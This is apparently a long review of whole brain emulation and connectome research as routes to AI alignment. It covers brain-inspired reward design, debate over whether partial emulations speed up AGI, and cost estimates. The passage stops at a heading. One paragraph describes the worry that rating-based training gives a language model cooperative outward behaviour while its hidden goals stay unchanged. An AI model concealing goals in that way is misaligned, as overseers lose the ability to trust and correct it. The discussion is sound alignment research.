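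Byrnes expects connectomes to teach people more about innate drives than about the brain's learning algorithm. Much of the cortex's wiring is the result of what one animal has learned, so mapping it is like obtaining a trained AI model's parameters without the procedure that trained it. The wiring of the steering subsystem is much closer to the design itself.

He restated the case in 2026, in the discussion under *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*. The steering subsystem contains a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Laboratories carefully characterise about ten a year, so finishing at that pace would take centuries. A connectome would help researchers choose which groups to study, though it wouldn't identify the neurons behind compassion.

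Byrnes thinks research on the brain's social drives needs deliberate support because nobody has to do it to build AGI. A system that learns from rewards has a reward and machinery that pursues it. Companies must get the machinery working before they have a product, but they can build something powerful with a badly chosen reward. Byrnes wants researchers to understand the social drives before anyone works out the brain's learning algorithm. Otherwise, people might know how to build a brain-like AGI but not how to make it compassionate, even if they wanted to.

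Timing is still a problem. In 2023 Byrnes said it wasn't crazy to hope for a whole primate connectome in the 2020s and a human one in the 2030s. By 2026 he was suggesting a bare-bones human connectome around 2040, or 2050 or later with less money, followed by years of analysis. Animal maps would come sooner, but he worries that human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees.

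In the same exchange, the essay's author raised the more basic doubt that a mind may re-examine and change its values as it becomes more intelligent, and that research on rewards alone might never explain which values last. Byrnes answered that each human generation hands the world to the next without any guarantee that its values will last, relying on its successors having good dispositions. The author replied that people can do this because their successors are human, which an AI is not. This seems right as far as it goes, but Byrnes's proposal still has a reasonable purpose, which is to find out how evolution produced those dispositions.

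### From a brain map to an AI's rewards

*Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (2025), which Marblestone and Payne wrote for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that Congress give the National Science Foundation $150 million over five years to map five small mammal brains. About $50 million would buy equipment, and the rest would pay for staff, materials and computing.

The work would go to a focused research organisation, a nonprofit that hires a full-time team to build one thing and then winds down. Marblestone co-founded Convergent Research, which creates such organisations, and Payne runs one of them, E11 Bio, which is developing cheaper brain-mapping methods. Both know the technology well, but they also have an interest in seeing it funded.

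Marblestone and Payne chose animals with contrasting social lives. The five brains would come from a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole (which forms lasting pair bonds), a tree shrew (which is territorial), and a naked mole-rat (which lives in highly cooperative colonies). Comparing the brains could show which reward circuits mammals share and which vary with social behaviour.

| Year | Planned result |
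|---|---|
| 1 | Working microscopes and a pilot map of 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse brain |
| 2 | A complete male mouse connectome, labelled by cell type and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labelled reward circuits and an online viewer for AI laboratories |
| 4 | Maps of three more species and a public search for recurring circuit patterns |
| 5 | Finished datasets, with the facility open to outside users |

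Developers currently shape language models partly by rewarding answers that people rate highly. Marblestone and Payne worry that this trains outward behaviour without changing a model's hidden goals, much as a sociopath can learn to appear cooperative. Mammals instead have several deep-brain structures that send separate, sometimes competing reward signals, which encourage bonding, parenting and play. A map of these circuits is supposed to be a reference design for an AI's rewards.

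Getting from the map to a safer AI would take several more steps:

1. Trace which neurons feed into the cells that distribute reward signals, and compare those inputs across species.
2. Record from these circuits and switch them on and off in living animals to learn what each one responds to.
3. Describe the result as a mathematical function, including how the signals combine and when each one fades.
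4. Train an AI with a version of that function.
5. Test whether it behaves better than an AI trained on human ratings, especially in unfamiliar situations.

The program would cover the first step and leave most of the others to outside researchers.

Mineault and colleagues describe how the brain's rewards differ from those in ordinary AI training. An AI's reward is usually a fixed function of what happens in its environment, whereas an animal computes its rewards internally, from many separate drives that change with age and circumstance. Many of these drives also weaken as the animal satisfies them, so water is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but stops being rewarding once it has drunk enough. An AI with rewards of this kind might have less reason to pursue one goal without limit.

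Songbirds are the clearest example of an animal learning a standard from others and turning it into a reward. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own singing with the memory. Its dopamine neurons, which carry reward signals, fire more when a note sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. If human brains turn moral examples into rewards in a similar way, the mechanism would be well worth understanding, but nobody has traced such a circuit in people.

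Neural activity, as well as wiring, could provide information about rewards. In a standard theory, dopamine neurons signal a prediction error, δ = r + γV′ − V, where r is the reward, V is the value the animal expected from its present situation, V′ is the value it expects from the next one, and γ discounts the future. If researchers can measure δ and estimate the expected values, they can solve for r. For example, if an animal expected 10, nothing further is coming, and the error is −3, the reward was 7. In practice, dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal, and their activity also depends on the animal's internal state.

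Comparing brains with artificial networks has been less informative. Vision scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks AI models by how well they predict brain recordings, barely improved over six years. In a language experiment, a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain activity equally well. So similar activity doesn't reveal what goal a system was trained on, which is a good reason to study reward circuits directly.

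Translating an animal's drives into something an AI can use may be the hardest step. Touch, warmth and the smell of offspring have no obvious equivalent for a language model, so an engineer would have to choose substitutes, and a bad choice could undo the benefit. A vole's attachment to its mate is also different from concern for strangers. Byrnes accepts that engineers would need to edit human drives before giving them to an AI, but they can't tell from a wiring diagram which edits are safe.

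### The NeuroAI roadmap

The 2024 roadmap by Mineault and colleagues, including Marblestone and Payne, covers a much wider range of ideas. Besides reward circuits, it includes proposals to copy the robustness of animal vision, train AI on brain recordings, and use neuroscientists' methods to understand artificial networks. Foresight Institute has asked for similar projects, including AI systems with specialised functions such as empathy.

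The roadmap also includes detailed brain simulation, which Mineault and colleagues call perhaps the most direct path to a human-like AI. They expect it to take many years and to use computing power very inefficiently. They prefer to copy selected features, such as the capacity for cooperation, because copying a whole mind would also copy its faults. Copying selected features avoids having to find a trustworthy person to upload, but it requires knowing which features matter and whether they still work in isolation. They consider Byrnes's proposal valuable but don't evaluate it separately, because it overlaps with others in the roadmap.

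*NeuroAI for AI safety* (2024), a shorter summary, acknowledges that neuroscience has moved far too slowly to influence AI. The number of neurons that researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Over five years, that means roughly twofold growth for electrodes, ninefold for imaging, and between 64-fold and a thousandfold for AI computing.

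Binder's objections are nevertheless weaker against brain maps than against running emulations. Mapping a mouse brain doesn't require anyone to solve plasticity or give up a human brain. Research on drives also addresses how to make an AI care about human values, since knowing those values doesn't guarantee that a language model cares about them. But no one has yet used a mammal's reward wiring to make an AI safer, so the benefit is speculative. The roadmap team adds that better brain data would help medicine even if it did little for AI. That may justify public spending on the maps, but a funder concerned only with AI safety would still need evidence that the later steps can work in time.

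## Whether emulation research would speed up dangerous AI

Emulation research could make AI more dangerous even if emulations themselves were safe. In 2011 and 2014 the worry was that it would lead to neuromorphic AI first. The 2026 essay under which Byrnes defended connectomics extends this worry to almost any serious attempt to emulate a human brain. Its author is almost certainly Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who posts online as TsviBT, because the author refers readers to TsviBT's notes and Byrnes mentions a paper on "logical induction" that Benson-Tilsen co-wrote. The essay dates from June 2026 or later, because it cites an investment that became public that month.

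Benson-Tilsen objects to what researchers would produce on the way to a true human emulation. He thinks the emulation itself would carry large risks, but that they would probably be worth taking given the danger from AGI.

### The argument from partial emulations

His argument runs as follows:

1. A human emulation needs many separate advances. Researchers have to reproduce how neurons fire, how they connect, how synapses change over minutes, and how gene activity and the shapes of cells change over hours and days.
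2. These advances will come gradually. Some parts of the brain are much harder than others to reach, measure or compute, so researchers won't solve them all at once.
3. Long before anyone can emulate a person, researchers will therefore be able to emulate some of what makes people intelligent. Benson-Tilsen calls the results partial brain emulations. They needn't look like minds. A model of one neuron that stayed accurate over long periods would count, and he includes the tools and knowledge for making such models.
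4. AI developers can take these pieces, combine them with their own methods and train the result to be as capable as possible.
5. That would bring powerful AI sooner, without human values and before anyone knows how to make it safe.
6. The research therefore does harm until it almost completely succeeds. As a rough guess, Benson-Tilsen puts the bad range at anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problems solved.
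7. A program that makes real progress is much more likely to stop somewhere in that range than to finish.

One participant in the discussion replied that a sensible project would start with flies and mice, and that an emulated mouse would never become a superintelligence however long it ran. Benson-Tilsen answered that he worried somebody else could take the emulated mouse's cortex, make it many times larger and train it like any other AI while the project worked up to a human brain.

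He sees a precedent in AI safety research. In his view, safety researchers who publicly studied how intelligent systems work sped up AI without learning how to make it safe.

Part of the argument is true by definition, because Benson-Tilsen defines emulation research as work that helps people reproduce the brain processes behind human intelligence. Such work could obviously help someone build AI. It is harder to say how much of what emulation advocates propose meets this definition, and how useful the pieces would be by themselves. Benson-Tilsen says he is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions recently.

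### Filling the gaps with machine learning

One reply is that researchers don't need to work out every detail of the brain. If they don't know how part of a neuron behaves, they could train a model to fill the gap. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, so some kind of inference is unavoidable.

Benson-Tilsen thinks that filling in parts of an emulation by training on overall performance undermines the reason for wanting one. People would trust an emulation because it works as a human brain does, but the trained parts aren't copied from a brain. Finding something that works is also much easier than finding what the brain uses, because usefulness is much easier to measure than humanness. Training therefore tends to make the model more capable without making it much more human.

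He imagines an emulation that behaves exactly like a person for 30 seconds. Its neurons then start to learn by rules that serve the same function as human ones but work differently, and over time it becomes increasingly alien. Its makers would also have shown AI developers how to turn an incomplete brain model into a capable system.

This risk depends on what the researchers train their models on. Zanichelli and colleagues mainly want to train on recordings of small animals' neurons, and a model fitted to a neuron's own activity has much less freedom to become inhuman than one rewarded for completing tasks. Even training on a task can recover real biology if the wiring is fixed in advance, as it did in Lappalainen's model of fly vision, but that model doesn't reproduce how a fly learns. Benson-Tilsen's objection is stronger for slow changes in neurons, because there is little data on them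 to fit. Zanichelli and colleagues don't include long-term learning in their minimum requirements for a brain emulation.

### How hard the last steps are

Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, supports the premise that an emulation program could make a lot of progress and still be far from finished. Researchers understand fairly well how neurons fire, but the rules of plasticity are harder to work out for slower changes. The slowest changes take days and weeks, as neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Microscopes that can resolve a synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapse from one day to the next.

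Most brain models therefore leave out long-term learning. Binder describes BAAIWorm, a simulated roundworm, as the most advanced model of a whole animal. It reproduces basic movements, but its synapses never change and it isn't a copy of any particular worm.

This also limits how much damage the earlier steps could do. Benson-Tilsen thinks a human emulation that couldn't learn would be about as useful as a modern language model. If researchers discover the learning rules last, most partial emulations before then will be unable to learn, and AI developers, who already have language models, won't gain much from them. The harm would then start near the end of the program rather than at 5 percent.

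But the rules could easily come earlier, because researchers can study learning in cultured neurons or in mice without scanning a human brain. If they worked out the rules while a human scan was still unaffordable, AI developers could use them in networks of their own design, perhaps decades before a human emulation existed. This order should worry Benson-Tilsen most, and the standard plan of starting with small animals makes it fairly plausible.

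It would also be hard to tell how close a research program was to succeeding. An expert quoted by MIT's McGovern Institute says scientists don't agree on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

### Could a project keep its results secret?

A closed project might avoid the problem by sharing nothing until it had a complete human emulation. Benson-Tilsen considers this implausible. The work would take many years and many people, some of whom would leave and take their knowledge with them. Competitors could learn what to try from even a rumour that a method works. Binder estimates that a one-year human scan would need at least 1,500 workers at its peak, which would make secrecy hard to maintain.

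Researchers could also try to copy a brain without learning how it works, as the 2008 roadmap described. Benson-Tilsen accepts that this is possible in principle. With a perfect atomic scanner, a team could scan a brain, simulate every atom and, if the simulation failed, end the project without publishing anything. In practice, he thinks, a team would have to build partial models and test them on small pieces of tissue. Methods that could copy a whole brain could also copy a small piece of cortex, which might be all an AI developer wanted.

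Secrecy would be a sharp change from how the field works now. Google Research lets anyone browse its map of a cubic millimetre of human cortex, which contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) describes a project to give more biologists access to the imaging methods behind the fly connectome. Popular AI's *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (2026) reports that when the male fly map came out, outside developers quickly turned it into running networks and connected them to video games and Bitcoin trading. These projects show how quickly people outside neuroscience start using a new dataset, though they are not evidence that a fly's wiring improves AI.

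A more realistic option would be to publish some results, such as wiring maps, and withhold others, such as learning rules. That would reduce the risk only if a project's staff could recognise a dangerous result before publishing it, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that researchers or their funders are good at this. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to check that an emulation was faithful, and any group that succeeded in secret would have sole control of the first emulated people.

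### Who would use the results

Benson-Tilsen names two groups that he thinks would use partial emulations to build AI. One is Flourish, a startup that the neuroscientist Thomas Reardon and the former Amazon executive Rob Williams founded in 2025. Hoodline (2026) also lists Jacob and Joshua Vogelstein of the investment firm Catalio as founders. Flourish reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Jeff Bezos (Deutscher 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*). It is setting up its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, to study cortical columns, small repeating groups of neurons in the cortex. Benson-Tilsen quotes one of its neuroscientists, who wants data that will "support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain.

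The other group is the Astera Institute, which Jed McCaleb co-founded. Astera (2025) committed more than $600 million over ten years to a neuroscience program under Doris Tsao. Two months later, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (McCaleb, 2026) announced over $1 billion for brain-inspired AGI, which McCaleb hopes will be safe and aligned. The two programs will work closely, and Astera expects principles from the brain to guide the design of its AI.

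There would be demand for partial results from emulation research. Even Schons, who favours emulation, describes it as a way to study the brain's computational solutions "so that we might deploy them elsewhere." It is less clear whether those solutions would add much to AI as capable as today's, since recent AI progress has owed little to neuroscience.

The most likely benefit is efficiency. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Reardon wants an artificial one that needs no more than 50. Deutscher reports that Flourish hopes to use less than a tenth of the power of current hardware and expects a breakthrough within five years. Flourish also plans to release a model that keeps learning as people use it. Astera's *Neuro-AI* gives similar reasons for studying the brain, describing today's models as uneven in ability and very inefficient. An efficient design could matter even if it gave AI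 no new abilities, because developers could run many more copies on the same electricity.

A defender of emulation in the discussion thought the worry was irrelevant because AI companies were improving their systems without help from brain research. The defender believed the companies would build AGI anyway unless governments banned it, in which case nobody could use the research results.

Benson-Tilsen argued that an emulation could rescue people from AGI only if it had some important ability that AI lacked, and that a project that produced such an emulation would first have put that ability into a computer. He also thought a ban would make emulation research more dangerous, because governments would find it hard to stop people from discovering new AI methods on paper or with small computers, and an emulation program would give those people ideas.

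The first answer works well against the hope that an emulated person could improve themselves into a superintelligence. It works less well if the goal is trustworthy supervision of AI, because someone might want emulated people as supervisors for their values, even if AI was already better at everything else. In that case, partial emulations might offer AI developers nothing they needed, although Binder's doubts about cost and timing would still apply.

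### The exchange with Byrnes

Although Byrnes was enthusiastic about connectomics, he accepted the essay's main point about organisations that aim to create human emulations. If he knew only that someone planned to do emulation research, he would guess that the work was harmful, though he would want to ask questions first. Benson-Tilsen said that he slightly believed wiring maps might do more good than harm, and that he had aimed his argument at complete emulation programs rather than at mapping alone.

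Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen disagreed about how much a connectome would reveal. Byrnes thinks the dangerous thing to discover is the cortex's learning algorithm, and that a connectome would reveal little about it that neuroscientists couldn't find in existing data. Thousands of small studies have examined cortical circuits in detail, and atlases already show which genes each type of mouse cortical cell uses. He isn't worried that someone could copy the cortex without understanding it, because he thinks the simulation would be too slow. He says that even the fastest modern computer couldn't run the 1972 video game Pong at normal speed by simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. Benson-Tilsen still thought that publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations easier to build. He added that researchers might get useful ideas from human cortex that they couldn't get from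 mouse cortex.

This disagreement stemmed from a larger one about strategy. Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay AGI, so he opposes anything that noticeably reduces the protection people get from not knowing how the brain works. Byrnes also wants delay, but he thinks AGI will come eventually, because preventing it would require stopping basic AI research worldwide. He therefore wants to prepare for it, and thinks slow projects such as connectomics need to start now. He said that speeding up AGI should count heavily against a project but not always rule it out.

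Benson-Tilsen agreed that nobody could stop AGI research forever, but thought treaties, professional norms and social stigma could delay it significantly. Byrnes considered that extraordinarily unlikely, partly because researchers who work on new kinds of AI often sincerely believe they are making it safer, and can persuade regulators that they are.

They also drew different lessons from the past. Benson-Tilsen said many people had accepted slightly faster AI in return for progress on safety, usually with bad results, and that funders had failed to predict this. He compared a funder to a buyer in a used-car lot who knows there is a good car but can't tell which one, and so should shop elsewhere. Byrnes called this an overreaction and said funders have to judge each proposal on its merits. He pointed out that the logical induction paper would fail Benson-Tilsen's standard. Benson-Tilsen agreed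 and said the paper probably shouldn't have been published.

Using numbers he admitted were made up for illustration, Benson-Tilsen then said that shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years would not be worth a 0.1 percent better chance of solving alignment within ten years. He also thought AGI was more likely than not to be over 20 years away, though he assumed nobody else agreed. Byrnes put the chance of such a long wait somewhat below half, and the exchange ended there.

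### Binder's estimate of the acceleration

Binder tried to calculate how much faster AGI would arrive if somebody spent $100 million on emulation research. His answer was about a day. He multiplied neuroscience's share of AI progress by the share of neuroscience that $100 million would pay for:

Acceleration in years = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ annual spending on relevant neuroscience)

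The time left until AGI doesn't appear in the formula because two effects cancel. If AGI were further away, neuroscience would contribute to more AI progress, but the $100 million would be a smaller share of all the neuroscience done by then.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of annual spending on relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
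| Product, as a share of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AGI arrives sooner by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

For the first row, Binder listed 20 major innovations in AI. Neuroscience directly inspired two of them, the neural network itself and a design for processing images, both from before 1990. It had a weak influence on five and none on the other 13, including the transformer. He concluded that neuroscience might deserve 20 percent of the credit over the whole history of the field, about 5 percent over the past 15 years, and almost none over the past five. Spending also suggests that neuroscience contributes little. AI companies spend $100 billion to $200 billion a year on research, against $2 billion to $4 billion for neuroscience that deals with how brains compute. If brain research were a much better source of ideas than this implies, the companies would be making a huge mistake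 by not funding it. Flourish's $500 million doesn't change the comparison much, since it is at most half a percent of one year's AI research spending.

The 10 percent figure allows for a breakthrough. If neuroscience has a 20 percent chance each decade of supplying a missing idea worth five years of progress, the expected gain is one year per decade.

The second row assumes that relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, half the amount Binder used in the spending comparison. Using the amount from that comparison would halve the acceleration. The appendix containing this calculation is mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Binder calls such estimates rough.

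Benson-Tilsen could accept all the history and still reject Binder's estimate. He agrees that AI has taken little from neuroscience so far, but thinks this is because neuroscience hasn't progressed far enough to be useful. Binder counts a dollar spent on emulation the same as any other dollar spent on relevant neuroscience, while Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation research is dangerous because it directly targets the parts that matter for AI. If spending $100 million on emulation created even a 1 percent chance of bringing AGI forward by two years, the expected acceleration would be about a week, nine times Binder's central figure. Nobody has good evidence for a number like that, but a historical average can't rule it out.

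A $100 million program wouldn't come close to producing a human emulation. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a program a hundred times larger would bring AGI forward by about 11 weeks on the central estimate and by a year on the high one.

For a project of modest size, though, Binder's figure changes the tradeoff that Byrnes and Benson-Tilsen were arguing about. Losing two years to raise the chance of solving alignment by 0.1 percentage points is worthwhile only if a year of delay adds less than 0.05 points to that chance. If the project loses only 0.8 days, it is worthwhile unless a year of delay adds more than about 47 points. Byrnes would then clearly be right, provided that a brain map did improve the odds by 0.1 points.

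Binder's estimate also depends on ordinary AI research continuing. Under a ban on AGI development, most of the other 97 percent of progress would stop, and neuroscience could account for a much larger share of what remained. So the estimate is least reliable during a long ban, which is when Binder thinks emulations would be most useful.

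## What an emulation program would cost

Estimates for scanning one human brain run from under $100 million to about $100 billion, and none of them covers everything a working emulation would need. Estimates for mapping a mouse brain vary almost as much. People have counted different steps and assumed different tools, some of which don't exist yet.

Most later figures start from *Scaling up connectomics*, a 2023 report by Wellcome, a British medical research charity, on how to map a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons's summary, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Twenty microscopes would run for about five years, and the whole project could take up to 17 years.

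In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, Payne (2024) used these estimates to argue for a cheaper method. His organisation, E11 Bio, expects molecular barcodes, expansion microscopy and better software to make a mouse connectome at least 100 times cheaper by the end of 2029.

Zanichelli and colleagues published a cost calculator, the Budget Guesstimator, alongside their report. A user picks an animal and an imaging method and gets a breakdown of the costs. The formulas and inputs are public, so anyone who doubts an assumption can change it and see how the total changes. Before that, people mostly kept their estimates in private spreadsheets or passed them on in conversation.

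The table lists the main estimates. A scan is imaging only, while a connectome also includes tracing the neurons.

| Target | Source and year | What the figure covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish or insect emulation | Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025 report | Data and models for a brain with under a million neurons | Low hundreds of millions |
| Mouse scan | Wellcome, 2023 | Electron microscopy | $200–300 million |
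| Mouse proofreading | Wellcome, 2023 | Human labour | $7–21 billion |
| Mouse connectome | Payne, 2024 | A hoped-for 100-fold saving on Wellcome's total | About $80–220 million |
| Mouse connectome | Schons, 2025 | Proofreading mostly automated | $150–250 million to set up, then $30–90 million per brain |
| Five small mammal connectomes | Marblestone and Payne, 2025 | Equipment and five years of work | $150 million |
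| Mouse emulation | Schons, 2026 | The first convincing model | About $1 billion |
| Human scan | Song, 2023 | Imaging every synapse in a year | Under $100 million |
| Human scan | Binder, 2026 | Expansion microscopy with faster optics | $1–4 billion |
| Human scan | Binder, 2026 | Electron microscopy | About $100 billion |
| Human connectome | Schons, 2026 | The first one, at today's equipment prices | About $100 billion |
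| Human emulation | Schons, 2026 | The first convincing model | Tens of billions |

Zanichelli and colleagues also chart the cost per neuron and mark how low it would have to fall for a connectome to fit a given budget. The threshold is about $14 per neuron for a mouse connectome on a $1 billion budget and $1.20 for a human one on a $100 billion budget. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent zebrafish work costs roughly $100. The chart extends the trend to about $1 by 2030, which would put a mouse connectome at $70 million and a human one at $86 billion. That would be a very steep fall, since Schons reports that proofreading alone still costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents.

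### Why a mouse might cost $30 million or $20 billion

Most of the difference comes from proofreading. According to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*, researchers and volunteers spent an estimated 33 person-years correcting the female fly's connectome, or about half an hour per neuron. Wellcome estimated that a mouse might take 100,000 person-years with 2023 technology. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and each one would take roughly six times as long. The $7 billion to $21 billion works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so this part of the budget is essentially wages.

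Google's PATHFINDER software could remove most of that labour. At the speed Schons quotes, 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, people would need about 7.4 million hours, or 3,700 person-years, to proofread a whole mouse brain. At the same wages, this would cost $260 million to $780 million.

Dividing Wellcome's figure by the 84-fold speed-up that Schons reports gives a lower range of $80 million to $250 million. The two estimates differ because the 84-fold figure assumes that people currently proofread 800 cubic micrometres an hour, while 100,000 ordinary working years would imply about 2,500. On either estimate, proofreading would cost between about the same as imaging and a few times more, rather than dozens of times more. But nobody has yet used the software on a whole mouse brain, and poorer images would leave more errors for people to fix.

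The cost per brain also depends on how many brains a project maps, because it can reuse its microscopes. Schons's budget template assumes five years of work, $50 million of microscopes, a thousand high-end AI chips and staff who cost $150,000 a year each. Schons thinks the average cost could fall below $50 million per mouse brain if a project mapped several. Even with the lowest set-up and running costs in the template, the project would have to map at least eight to get there. With the highest running costs, $90 million per brain, the average would stay above $50 million however many it mapped.

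Marblestone and Payne ask for $150 million to map five brains, or $30 million each. Schons's template puts the cost of mapping five mouse brains at $300 million to $700 million. Marblestone and Payne's $50 million for equipment matches the template's budget for microscopes, but the template includes at least another $100 million in set-up costs. Their proposal therefore looks underfunded unless the technology improves quickly.

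Wellcome's upper estimate is about 700 times Marblestone and Payne's price per brain. Automated proofreading could explain a factor of roughly 100, and sharing equipment among several brains could explain much of the rest. Both savings are plausible, but nobody has demonstrated either on a whole mammalian brain. A US National Institutes of Health program begun in 2023 aims to scan only about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033.

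### Scanning a human brain

Binder's memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, measures imaging work in scope-years. A scope-year is one microscope imaging continuously for a year.

Zanichelli and colleagues calculated that 20 of the fastest electron microscopes would need roughly four years to scan a mouse brain. Binder writes that the microscopes "took roughly four years" to do this, but nobody has done it. Twenty microscopes running for four years is 80 microscope-years. A human brain is 2,400 times larger, so scanning one would take about 190,000 microscope-years.

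Even the estimate of 80 scope-years for a mouse is optimistic, because it assumes that each machine captures 200 million voxels a second, the top of Binder's range. At the bottom of the range, a mouse would take about 160 scope-years and a human about 380,000. Collins and colleagues estimate about 140 scope-years for a mouse.

Binder says that these microscopes cost $500,000 to $10 million each, last three to five years, and cost about as much again to maintain. A project that used each machine for its whole life would need 38,000 to 63,000 of them to scan one human brain. The total would be between $38 billion and $1.3 trillion, so Binder's round figure of $100 billion is towards the low end.

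Expansion microscopy could be much cheaper. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The LICONN demonstration took 6.5 hours to image tissue that had measured a thousandth of a cubic millimetre before expansion. At that rate, one microscope running all year would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres of original tissue.
2. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would take roughly 900,000 scope-years at this speed.
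3. A newer light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM captures voxels 56 times faster. With that speed, the total would fall to about 16,000 scope-years.

The last step is hypothetical. ExA-SPIM doesn't yet have the resolution needed to trace every neuron, and Binder assumes that LICONN's way of preparing tissue would provide it.

Sixteen thousand such microscopes, at $175,000 to $250,000 each, would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion and finish the scan in a year. Binder also estimates that the parts alone might cost $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion if the project built its own microscopes, and that 4,000 microscopes could do the same scan in four years for about $1 billion.

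These prices cover a single round of imaging, which can show only four to six kinds of protein. Labelling 20 kinds would take four or five rounds and raise the cost of a one-year scan to $11–20 billion. In his plan for a human upload, Dalrymple guessed that at least dozens of kinds would matter.

Preparing the tissue would also occupy 900 people for a year, or 1,500 with several rounds of staining. Technicians would cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would need about an hour and a half of hands-on work.

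The appendix with these details contains two slips. It allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of a block. The estimate of 16,000 scope-years implies nearly five days per block. The appendix also describes an expanded block as 16 centimetres wide, but a one-millimetre block expanded 16-fold is 16 millimetres wide. The laboratory would therefore have about 27 litres of gel in process at any time, not 25 to 30 cubic metres. Neither slip affects the scope-year estimate, but the laboratory could be much smaller than the appendix suggests.

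Dalrymple's estimate of 600,000 microscopes working for ten years comes to six million microscope-years, or 375 times Binder's figure. Both estimates are for light-sheet imaging of expanded tissue. They can differ this much because nobody has run such a system at the resolution and speed that a whole brain would require.

Aurelia Song of Nectome gave the lowest estimate. According to Foresight Institute's summary of her talk at its 2023 workshop, she said it was feasible to scan a human brain, including every synapse, within a year for under $100 million. At the lowest price Binder gives, $100 million would buy about 570 ExA-SPIM microscopes, with nothing left for staff. To finish in a year, each would have to work 28 times faster than the hypothetical system in Binder's calculation. The summary includes no explanation of the saving, and the claim isn't credible without a much faster microscope.

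### Tracing and storing the human scan

Expert reviewers spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting software errors in a reconstruction of a cubic millimetre of human cortex. At that rate, correcting the errors for 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million person-years. At the wages implied by Wellcome's estimate, this work would cost $10 trillion to $32 trillion.

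Applying the same rate to a mouse gives about 120,000 person-years, close to Wellcome's figure, so the rate is a reasonable guide to the methods of a few years ago. It may be a poor guide to the whole human brain, because the reviewers were working on cortex and about 68 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum.

An 84-fold improvement would still leave a cost of $125 billion to $375 billion. A human connectome therefore requires proofreading to become almost entirely automatic, as Schons assumes in estimating that the first one would cost $100 billion.

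Barcodes might solve this problem for mice but probably can't for people. E11 Bio's method requires every neuron to make its own combination of proteins, so researchers have to genetically alter the animal's neurons while it is alive. Someone who wanted to be emulated would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death, which better tracing software would not require.

Storage is another large cost. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 1 to 1.4 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). Binder assumes compression could shrink a zettabyte 100-fold. Cloud storage would then cost about $2.4 billion a year, or a project could buy its own hardware for $100 million to $500 million.

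Schons mentions only twofold lossless compression. At the same cloud prices, storing the compressed images would cost $120 billion a year, more than the most expensive scan in the table. Scanning a mouse brain produces about 500 petabytes of images, and Payne says that keeping them in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion. He suggests processing images as they come off the microscope and saving only a compact version. A human project would almost certainly have to do the same, but if the software made a mistake, researchers might have neither the original images nor the brain to go back to.

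### The costs that scan estimates leave out

A connectome doesn't reveal the plasticity rules, so Binder proposes learning them from a very large number of small experiments. In each one, technicians would grow a neuron of a known type, stimulate it in a particular way, wait, fix it with chemicals and record the state of its molecules. Fixing kills the neuron, so each experiment captures one moment.

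Binder estimates that each additional experiment would cost $30 to $100, on top of the equipment. The total depends on how many experiments researchers need, which nobody knows.

| Measurements | Cost of a one-year campaign |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About $5 million |
| 1 million | About $100 million |
| 10 million | $0.5–1 billion |
| 100 million | $5–10 billion |
| 10 billion | $0.5–1 trillion |

A million might be enough if researchers could study each type of neuron separately. If the plasticity rules also depended heavily on context, or on which types were connected, they might need 100 million or more. Binder thinks most differences between people lie in their wiring rather than in these rules, so most of this work would need to be done only once.

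Computer simulations of molecules could replace some of the experiments and would show the whole process instead of one moment, but they currently cost far too much. One published simulation of ten seconds of a single chemical pathway at one synapse took about 2,400 hours of processor-core time. Binder estimates that simulating one useful measurement would cost $20,000 to $2 million. Better algorithms could greatly reduce that cost, but they can't make the neurons in an experiment grow faster or reduce the chemicals it uses.

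Testing on animals would add to the cost. Binder expects researchers to emulate at least one complete mouse brain, probably several, and then perhaps monkey brains before a human one. Schons's figure of $1 billion for a first mouse emulation is a reasonable minimum for this stage.

The scan, storage, plasticity experiments and mouse emulation would together cost between $4 billion and $17 billion, assuming faster optics, one round of staining, automated proofreading and 100-fold compression. The upper end is close to Schons's estimate of "tens of billions" for a human emulation, and using several rounds of staining could by itself double that upper end.

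### Running one emulation

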